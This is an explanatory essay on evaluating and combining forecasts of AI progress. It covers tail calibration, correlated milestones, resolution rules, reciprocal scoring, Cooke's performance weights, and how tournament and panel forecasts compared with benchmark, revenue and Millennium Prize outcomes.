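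Short records can also make people who expect nothing to happen look more accurate than they are. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen.

### Tails that scores can miss

A good score is also weak evidence that a forecast's tail has the right shape. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that under any proper score, a forecast with a badly wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

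The log penalty provides a simple example. Let the truth be a standard normal distribution with density g(x), and let a forecaster mix in a 0.1% share of a Cauchy distribution with density c(x):

f(x) = 0.999 g(x) + 0.001 c(x)

The forecast's density is never below 0.999 times the true density g(x), so its log penalty is at most −ln 0.999, or about 0.001, higher than the true distribution's, whatever the outcome. But the forecast puts the chance of a value above 10 at roughly one in 30,000, when the true chance is about one in 10²³, which is a huge difference for someone insuring against such values.

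Weighted scores have the same limit, and Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that using several scores at once doesn't get around it. They propose checking the calibration of the tail directly, with two tests above a high threshold t. The first is about occurrence. The number of outcomes above t should match the sum of the probabilities that the forecasts gave to exceeding t. The second is about severity. For each outcome above t, one finds the percentile at which the excess x falls in the forecast's own distribution of excesses:

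F_t(x) = (F(t + x) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

If the tail is calibrated, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The occurrence test prevents the forecaster's dilemma from returning, even though the severity test uses only extreme outcomes. For example, the extremist in the earlier simulation gave outcomes above 1.64 an average probability of about 80%, but only 5% of outcomes were that high.

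Allen and colleagues applied the tests to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for central Europe. They compared two statistical corrections of the same weather model. One assumed a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value distribution, which is designed for extremes. Choosing by CRPS alone would have favored the logistic version, which scored about 1% better, even though its tail was much too thin. It failed both tests decisively at 10 and 15 millimeters of rain, where the other version did far better.

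About 400 of those outcomes were above 15 millimeters, while the 2022 tournament has so far produced four results on AI benchmarks and contests. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) penalizes models for miscalibrated tails during training, which also requires plenty of data. Tail calibration is a useful idea for forecasts of AI milestones, but it is not yet a practical way to test them.

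### Ten surprises or one

The calculation above assumes that the 229 questions are independent. AI milestones aren't, because many of them depend on the same underlying pace of progress. A forecaster might give each of ten milestones a 10% chance of arriving by some date. If the milestones were independent and the forecaster were right, the chance of at least seven arriving would be about one in 110,000, so seven arrivals would be overwhelming evidence that the forecasts were too low.

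Now suppose there is a 10% chance that progress is fast, and that each milestone has an 80% chance of arriving if it is and about a 2% chance if it isn't. Each milestone still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least seven arrive is now 8.8%, and seven arrivals are hardly stronger evidence than one.

All four AI results in the 2022 tournament were higher or earlier than most forecasters expected. If the results were independent, multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives a joint chance of one in 32,000. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the joint chance would be 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. The same calculations for the domain experts give one in 500 and 8.6%. The results count against the superforecasters either way, but how heavily depends on how correlated the results were, and four results are far too few to estimate that.

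The formula for averaging forecasters with correlated errors also applies to questions. If a forecaster's errors on different questions have a correlation of 0.8, ten questions provide about as much information about that person's bias as 1.2 independent ones. An analyst can allow for this by averaging the scores on related milestones and counting the average as a single result. Organizers can also ask forecasters for the probability that several milestones will all be reached, which shows whether they realized the milestones were linked.

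### Ceilings and fine print

Benchmarks can't measure all of the upper tail because no score can exceed 100%. An AI that only just solves every problem gets the same score as one that could solve much harder problems. If the median forecast is 95%, the result can be at most 5 points above it but up to 95 points below. Errors in the answer key can reduce the highest achievable score further.

This makes it difficult to reward a forecaster who was right about very fast progress. If in January one person expects AI to nearly solve a benchmark by March and another expects it by December, they will forecast almost the same year-end score, despite a fourfold difference in how long they expect it to take. Asking when AI will first reach 90% would distinguish their forecasts. So would using a measure with no ceiling, such as METR's time horizon, as long as METR can still measure it reliably.

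The rules for resolving a question can also change the result. Several markets on whether an AI would win gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad didn't all resolve the same way. *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* resolved yes for the mathematics contest. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved no because it required a model that at least some outsiders could already use. *ai wins math olympiad in 2025* relied on two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, so a gold-level performance that neither recognized wouldn't count. At one point, traders in that market were paying 99.9 cents for a contract worth a dollar if the answer was no.

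In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders disagreed about whether a new model could qualify by solving the previous year's problems if it had never seen them. One of them pointed out that the original bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky covered any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Other rules mostly delay a milestone's official date. If a question requires a peer-reviewed paper, for example, that date can be many months after the AI's achievement. A low probability may therefore partly reflect doubts about the rules, which a scorer who ignores the rules can mistake for doubts about AI.

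### Whether yes-or-no forecasts reveal anything about harm

Some critics think yes-or-no forecasts are the wrong thing to score when the possible harm is extreme. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, a 2020 paper about pandemics, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo call it a "masquerade" to assess such risks with forecasting tournaments. A probability can't exceed 1, but the number of deaths can vary by many orders of magnitude, so a small error in the probability can accompany an enormous error in the estimated harm.

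Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put this into a formula. Let Pₓ be the probability that the harm exceeds x. The expected harm from events above a threshold K is:

G = K × P_K + ∫ Pₓ dx, with the integral running from K upwards

The first term is the probability of passing the threshold times the harm at the threshold. The second is the expected harm beyond it, which a forecast of P_K alone does not measure. If the tail follows a power law, with Pₓ proportional to x^(−α) and α above 1, the second term equals K × P_K/(α − 1). The table applies this to a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills more than a million people.

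| Tail exponent α | Expected deaths from pandemics above one million |
|---|---|
| 3 | 15,000 |
| 1.5 | 30,000 |
| 1.1 | 110,000 |
| 1 or less | infinite |

The yes-or-no forecast is 1% in every row and would get the same score in each. Real deaths can't exceed the world's population, so the last row means only that the very largest pandemics dominate the total. Taleb and his co-authors put the exponent for pandemics below 1. Past averages are little help with such tails. They calculate that with an exponent of about 1.13, it would take 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as one can from 30 observations of a normal distribution.

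Uncertain growth rates can produce these tails. If X = eʳ and the growth r follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2, the chance that X exceeds x is x^(−1/2), a tail exponent of only 0.5. Forecasts of AI time horizons also come from extrapolating uncertain growth rates. Their tails are milder if very high growth rates are less likely than the exponential distribution implies, as with a normal distribution.

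Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the superforecasting tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon, not to measure accuracy on tail events. The question writers chose events that they thought had a 10% to 90% chance. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events get rarer, although nobody had tested where that happens. This matters for AI forecasts because the superforecasters' record comes largely from a different kind of question from those to which they gave 1% or 2.3%.

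They also argue that society needs at least rough probabilities to decide which possible disasters to guard against. If it took precautions against all of them, anyone with a worst-case story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. They estimate that, with a threshold that catches half of the events that happen, superforecasters raise false alarms on about 16% of the events that don't, compared with about 31% for ordinary forecasters. They think a president who had raised their estimate of the chance of a 2020 pandemic from 1% to 10% in late 2019 might have acted differently. In their 2023 response, Taleb and colleagues ask whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference.

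Taleb's side is right that a single yes-or-no forecast can't replace an estimate of expected harm. But G is calculated entirely from probabilities of passing thresholds, so forecasts at several thresholds would help to estimate it. With an exponent of 3, a pandemic that kills ten million is 1,000 times less likely than one that kills a million, while with an exponent of 1.1 it is only about 13 times less likely. Tetlock and colleagues also recommend asking for whole distributions and using the log penalty when the aim is to assess tails. However, the highest thresholds can matter most and have the least data, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that it might take centuries to find out who is well calibrated there.

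### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

For questions that will resolve too late or never, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose paying people to predict each other. They split skilled forecasters into two separate groups and reward each person for being close to the other group's median. If you expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, your best strategy is to look for the truth yourself. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, recommend the method for forecasts of existential risk. (LEAP's scenario question also depends on other people's judgment, but on what they will think after the events.)

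Karger and colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions that did resolve, about things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first competed for prizes based on what happened, the second competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a random draw. The groups' median scores on a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring against reality, and both led to more accurate forecasts than giving people no incentive to be accurate.

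The reciprocal group did slightly worse on a second measure, which adds up the squared distance from the outcome to each of five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. Forecasters would do best on this measure by giving the same number for all five percentiles, so it shows little about whether the method produces good tail forecasts.

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues had two teams of proven forecasters estimate how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2021 was 110,212, but about 317,000 people had died by late September of that year. Reciprocal scoring can't penalize an error that both teams share, and nobody would discover the error if the question never resolved.

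The method also has several equilibria. If everyone expects everyone else to give a lazy answer, such as zero, forecasters who answer zero win the prize. Karger and colleagues try to prevent this by recruiting forecasters who care about their reputations and requiring them to explain their reasoning. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 exercise, 7 of 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the differences were small on average.

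A more serious problem for extreme outcomes is that the method discourages people from using private information. A forecaster who has seen an unreleased AI model might put the chance of a breakthrough at 20% but expect the other group to say 2%. Answering 2% then earns a better score. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, so that someone on the other side will probably have the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But one person's forecast barely moves a median, so whoever finds the information would also have to persuade about half of the team.

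## How combined forecasts of AI milestones have fared

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts on 172 questions between June and October 2022, and 38 of those questions had known answers by mid-2025. On the four AI results described earlier (MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Mathematical Olympiad), superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and domain experts gave 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

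*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points on the Olympiad problems, equivalent to solving five of the six perfectly. Google's score was officially certified, while former medalists graded OpenAI's proofs.

### What pooling achieved in the 2022 tournament

Across all 38 questions, taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation of the individual scores, which would move a typical participant up to about the 84th percentile. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so pooling gained over five times as much as choosing the most accurate group over the least accurate would have.

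But the pooled forecasts didn't beat a rule that extended each current trend. Weak evidence suggested that they beat a rule that assumed no change, while individual forecasters beat neither rule. Extending trends worked well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly. Still, extending a trend takes almost no effort, so a panel of 169 people ought to do better.

The same people who underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in climate technology. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and the median domain expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the median domain expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So their low AI forecasts didn't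 come from a general tendency to underestimate technology.

The superforecasters expected less change than the domain experts on all six questions. This made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate, which may help explain why the two groups did about equally well overall. On both climate questions, the two groups' medians erred in the same direction, so averaging them would have given a worse forecast than the superforecasters' median alone.

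In Jacob Steinhardt's 2021 contest on the platform Hypermind, forecasters expected the best score on the MMLU benchmark to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022. It reached 68%, which they had considered very unlikely. They also badly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast AI progress to the end of that year. Epoch AI analyzed the answers from 421 people, most of whom expected fast progress. Half of them thought that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2030, whereas the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did not give it a 50% chance until the 2040s. Nearly three-quarters of the AI Digest respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually five years or less.

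The table compares this survey's median forecasts with the results, and includes median forecasts from the experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, with a score of 1 for human experts. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real software problems, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld covers simple jobs on a computer. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems.

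| Forecast | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest: RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest: Cybench, end of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest: OSWorld, end of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest: yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
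| AI Digest: Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, 2025 | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |
| LEAP: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 19% | 31% | 40.7% |
| LEAP: FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 19% | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP: LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | about 7% | 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| LEAP: 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

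The AI Digest medians were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, a little high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points low on Cybench. Some forecasters who explained their Cybench forecasts reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

The FrontierMath median was accurate partly by luck. Some people answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and some after. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3's score of 24% already exceeded the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025. Judging by Epoch AI's figures, the earlier median was about 30 points too low and the later one about 10 points too high. The combined median was almost exactly right because these errors were in opposite directions and because of how many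 people happened to answer before and after the announcement.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. AI Digest had given forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, rather than 3.4-fold.

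About a third of the respondents also gave 80% intervals. Across the seven questions in the table, 77% of these intervals contained the result, ranging from 87% for SWE-bench Verified to 58% for revenue. This is good calibration, much better than that of most experts in Cooke's studies. But the 906 intervals concern only seven outcomes, so a single unusual result like revenue can change the overall percentage considerably.

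AI Digest also asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Many forecasters doubted that AI could give useful help to people with little training in biology. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.250 from answering 50% each time.

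Forecasters have also made the opposite error, overestimating how much language models would help people with laboratory biology. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomized trial in which people attempted three core laboratory tasks. Beforehand, the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of participants with only the internet would succeed, and 7% did. For participants with a language model, the median forecast was 27%, and 5% succeeded. Superforecasters were more accurate than either group of experts, as they had been on climate technology.

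In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machine intelligence after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be chance. AI Digest has opened a 2026 edition of the survey, which nobody can fully score until the year ends.

### LEAP's medians and what happened next

LEAP's experts first forecast FrontierMath in summer 2025, several months after most of the AI Digest respondents, yet their median for the end of that year was nine points lower. The public's median was lower still, at 27%. Part of the gap between LEAP's experts and the AI Digest respondents may come from the surveys' different starting figures. AI Digest used OpenAI's own result for o3, while LEAP used 19%, the best score in Epoch AI's tests, which often give lower results.

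The 2025 forecast missed modestly. The median expert's 75th percentile was 41%, so the score of 40.7% was within the range most experts thought plausible. The longer forecasts did much worse. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert's 75th percentile was 70% for the end of 2027 and 93% for the end of 2030, but AI reached 94% in September 2026.

The experts' quartiles show roughly how unlikely they thought this was. For the end of 2027, the median expert gave a 25th percentile of 38%, a median of 55% and a 75th percentile of 70%. If the log odds of the score follow a normal distribution, these answers imply about a 0.5% chance of a score of 94% or more. A linear pool of all the experts' distributions would also include their disagreement. Their medians had quartiles of 41% and 70%, which raises the chance to about 3%. That is five or six times as high, but the outcome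 was still far out in the tail, and AI reached that score 15 months before the deadline.

Extrapolating a simple trend would have been more accurate than the panel's forecast, but still not accurate. Between April and December 2025 the best score rose from 19% to 40.7%, or about 1.07 in log odds. An equal rise over the same length of time would have brought it to 67% by mid-September 2026. The actual rise was about three times as large, so a forecaster needed to expect a sharp acceleration to predict it.

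In a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed. Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%.

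A commenter on the institute's post cautioned against reading too much into the first jump. The test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% means it solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different ones, so AI had already shown more ability than any single score suggested. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 points. A score of 53%, or eight problems out of 15, is harder to explain as noise.

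The median also did not show that a quarter of the superforecasters had expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. A reader who saw the whole spread would have been less surprised.

The forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are also likely too low, since the record had nearly reached the panel's end-of-year medians by May. Todd did better, forecasting six hours with a range of roughly five to nine. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

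Revenue again grew faster than people expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very fast progress, put the largest company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue by the end of the year may be too high.

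Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that developments company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline is biased toward finding that they were too slow. A forecast for the end of 2026 that is too low can be proved wrong as soon as AI passes it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the year is over. Scoring in October will therefore find more forecasts that were too slow than too fast, even if both errors are equally common. This bias can't explain the misses on questions that closed at the end of 2025, or a FrontierMath score that passed the forecast for 2030. But the differences in Todd's ranking could shrink as slower questions resolve. Most forecasters were right,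 for example, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

### The Millennium Prize problems

The largest surprise came in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the remaining six.

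The experts' median probabilities were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 3% to 20% for 2027, 10% to 50% for 2030, and 30% to 81% for 2040. The superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarizes the forecasters' reasons. Those who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year or 18 months. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. These forecasters also cited that summer's Olympiad results and rising FrontierMath scores.

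Forecasters who gave low probabilities replied that Olympiad problems take an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can occupy a career. Several thought current AI could recombine known ideas but not produce the new ones such a problem would need. One cited the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems.

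Other forecasts did not predict faster progress. Todd reports that the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve an unsolved problem of this kind until about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has stricter terms, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In August 2025 the pooled forecast gave this a 27% chance before 2030, with a median date of August 2035. In June 2026 the chance was still 27%, and the median date was four months later than before. AI had meanwhile proved several of Paul Erdős's open conjectures, though mathematicians considered most of them relatively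 easy. Only 17 or 18 people had forecast on the question, so the forecast may have changed little because few of them were revisiting it.

OpenAI announced its AI-generated solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026 (Klainerman 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November, also with AI. The Navier–Stokes solution came within a year of the LEAP survey and 20 months after Hassabis's remark. Hassabis was about right on the timing and the problem but wrong on the company.

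By then AI was also solving less famous research problems. Epoch AI had collected 49 open problems and graded them by importance. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026 AI had solved five of them alone and people working with AI had solved another five. These ten were 6 of the 22 "moderately interesting" problems, 2 of the 18 in the next grade, 1 of the 6 "major advances" and 1 of the 3 "breakthroughs". The numbers are too small to show a pattern, but the share solved did not fall steadily as importance rose, as many low forecasts had assumed it would.

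### What the median, the mean and the upper quartile gave

LEAP published the experts' median and other percentiles for this question, but not the mean. For 2027, a quarter of the answers were between 0% and 3%, a quarter were between 3% and 10%, a quarter were between 10% and 20%, 15% of them were between 20% and 44.5%, and 10% were above 44.5%. These percentiles put the mean between 10.7%, if every answer were at the bottom of its range, and 24.9%, if every answer were at the top. The midpoint is about 18%.

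The median probability of an AI solution by the end of 2027 is 10%, the mean is about 18% and the upper quartile is 20%. Taken at face value, the event was a tail outcome under the median but not under the other two. The log penalties are 2.3, 1.7 and 1.6, respectively. The choice of summary statistic matters more for 2030, where the median is 20%, the mean about 31% and the upper quartile 50%. For 2040, the mean is probably lower than the median, at about 55% compared with 60%.

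On an earlier Metaculus question, the median forecast scored slightly better than the mean. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by the users clearthis and Caracoa, set a deadline of July 2025. Its 73 forecasters had a median of 1% and a mean of 2.8%. No AI solved a problem in time, so the log penalty was 0.01 for the median and 0.03 for the mean. If one had, the penalties would have been 4.6 and 3.6. The mean was the better choice if the true chance was above about 1.75%, but we can't tell from one outcome whether it was.

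### The two-year rule

LEAP's question resolves on credible reports from the Clay institute that someone has found a solution, but all of these comparisons treat it as asking when AI would find a proof. Without such a report, the answer is "no". If people share the credit with AI, a majority of five specialists must also agree that AI's part was original and important, and that the solution probably needed it.

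In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, explains how the Clay institute's rules for accepting a solution affected his forecasts. The institute accepts a solution only after a suitable outlet has published it, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. In the one case so far, the Poincaré conjecture, this took about seven years. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because an AI would have needed to publish a solution by the end of 2025. For 2030, when the rules were less of an obstacle, he gave 40%, twice the panel's median.

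The 2027 question may well resolve "no", even though AI solved the problem in 2026. Mayland's forecast of 2% would then get a log penalty of 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the experts' median and 0.22 for their upper quartile. The forecasters who most clearly foresaw fast progress in mathematics would get the worst official scores unless they had also taken the resolution rules into account.

One can use the 2030 answers to estimate what the panel thought about a proof itself. Suppose every forecaster knew the two-year rule, and expected a two-thirds chance that the Clay institute would confirm a proof in time if one appeared by the end of 2028. The experts' median of 20% then implies a 0.20/(2/3), or 30%, chance of a proof by that date. If the chance was the same in each of the 39.5 months after the survey, the chance of a proof in the first 27.5 months, by the end of 2027, is:

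1 − 0.7^(27.5/39.5) = 22%

The same steps give about 35% for the mean and 62% for the upper quartile. On this reading, even the median forecaster didn't consider an AI proof by the end of 2027 a tail outcome, and the top quarter of the experts considered it more likely than not. The two-thirds figure is a guess, and some forecasters certainly hadn't read the rules so carefully. The panel's real expectation for a proof by then was probably between 10% and 22%.

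### How much one surprise should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much trust a group should lose. Suppose a reader has two hypotheses about a group's AI forecasts, that they are about right or that they are much too slow. Then:

odds that they are about right, afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability the group gave) / (probability if the group was too slow)

The experts' median forecast for an AI proof by the end of 2027 was 10%. Suppose a reader initially has equal trust in the experts and in a forecaster who expected faster progress and would have said 50%. A proof by that date cuts the odds in the experts' favor to 1 to 5, so the reader's trust in them falls from 50% to 17%. If the 10% is replaced by the 22% that allows for the two-year rule, trust falls only to 31%.

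Metaculus gave its stricter event a 27% chance before 2030, or about 16% by the end of 2027 at a constant rate, and trust in it would fall to 24%. AI Impacts' researchers gave a median of 2054, which corresponds to about 7% by the end of 2027, so trust in them would fall to 12%. But they answered in December 2024, before the Olympiad gold and most of the progress on FrontierMath, so a fair comparison would penalize them less than people who answered nine months later.

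The result also depends on the reader's initial confidence in the LEAP experts and on the alternative forecast. Someone who was 90% sure that the experts were about right should still be 64% to 80% sure after this event alone. If the faster forecaster had said 30% instead of 50%, a reader who started at even odds and used the experts' median of 10% would end up 25% sure that the experts were about right.

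A second independent surprise of the same size would cut the reader's trust from 17% to 4%, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis should lower it much less, because the proof depended on the same rapid improvement in AI as the first surprise.

The event gives almost no reason to trust LEAP's experts over its superforecasters, or the reverse. Their median forecasts for 2030 were 20.4% and 20.5%, so the surprise counts equally against both groups. It distinguishes much better between individual forecasters. The experts' upper-quartile forecast for 2030 was five times their lower-quartile forecast. If the Clay institute confirms a solution in time, the odds that an expert at the upper quartile is the better forecaster, rather than one at the lower quartile, should therefore rise fivefold. For 2027 the ratio is nearly seven, but a low forecast for that year may only reflect knowledge of the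 rules.

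## Choosing and weighting the forecasters

An organizer can give more weight in the pool to the forecasters they trust more. Jaime Sevilla thinks this weighting matters much more than the choice of pooling rule. Even a pool with equal weights depends on someone's choice of which forecasters to invite.

### Weights from questions with known answers

Roger Cooke bases each expert's performance weight on their answers to about ten calibration questions from their own field, which they answer alongside the questions of real interest. The organizer knows or will learn the correct answers, but the expert doesn't know them. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes how the experts' answers become weights.

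For each calibration question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities pᵢ of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If sᵢ is the share of the N true values that fall in range i, the mismatch is:

D = 2N × (s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + … + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄))

Statistical accuracy is roughly the chance that a calibrated expert would have a mismatch of at least D. (It comes from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is only an approximation for ten questions.)

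Informativeness compares the expert's ranges with a broad background distribution. If rᵢ is the share of the background that lies in range i, then:

informativeness = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + … + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

For a benchmark score between 0% and 100%, with a uniform background distribution, a forecast with 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles at 20%, 50% and 80% has an informativeness of 0.23. Moving the outer percentiles to 35% and 65% raises it to 0.79.

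The organizer multiplies the two scores, drops experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off, and scales the remaining products to add up to 100%. The cut-off is the one that gives the resulting pool the best score. In this invented example with ten questions, it excludes the third expert:

| Expert | True values in each range | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
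| First | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 57% |
| Second | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 43% |
| Third | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0% |

The third expert is the most informative, but six true values fall outside that expert's 90% intervals. Informativeness can't make up for this because statistical accuracy varies far more among experts. In 33 real studies, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

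### Do the weights work on new questions?

In 32 of those 33 studies, the performance-weighted linear pool scored better than the equally weighted one on the questions used to set the weights. But this test overstates the benefit of performance weighting, because an expert who was lucky on ten questions gets a high weight, and the same lucky answers then improve the pool's score.

The decision analyst Robert Clemen therefore removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objects that this method is biased against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the prediction for that question.

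Colson and Cooke instead set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the pools on the rest, repeating this for every possible split (45 splits for a study with ten questions). Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 42 wins would be about one in five million.

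Performance weights gained their advantage by producing sharper forecasts. On the new questions, their pools were much more informative than the equal-weighted ones, though their average statistical accuracy was lower (0.43 versus 0.54). Two test questions are too few to reliably reveal that a pool is too narrow. If its 90% intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time, both answers will fall inside them in 49% of cases. So these results are good evidence for using performance weights to get a sharper forecast, but weaker evidence for using them to estimate a tail.

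Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in skill or only in luck. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, which would make little difference if nobody were consistently better. The gaps in performance between members were much larger in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, and chance would produce such gaps less than once in a million tries. This shows that skill carries over between questions in the same study, but not that it lasts for years.

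An AI panel such as LEAP could use its own resolved questions for calibration. But the accuracy formula treats questions as independent, and AI milestones depend on a shared pace of progress. An expert who misjudged that pace might miss six questions out of ten because of that one error and receive no weight, while someone who happened to assume the right pace would receive nearly all the weight.

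### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The 2022 tournament was partly designed to find out whether accuracy on near-term questions could show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

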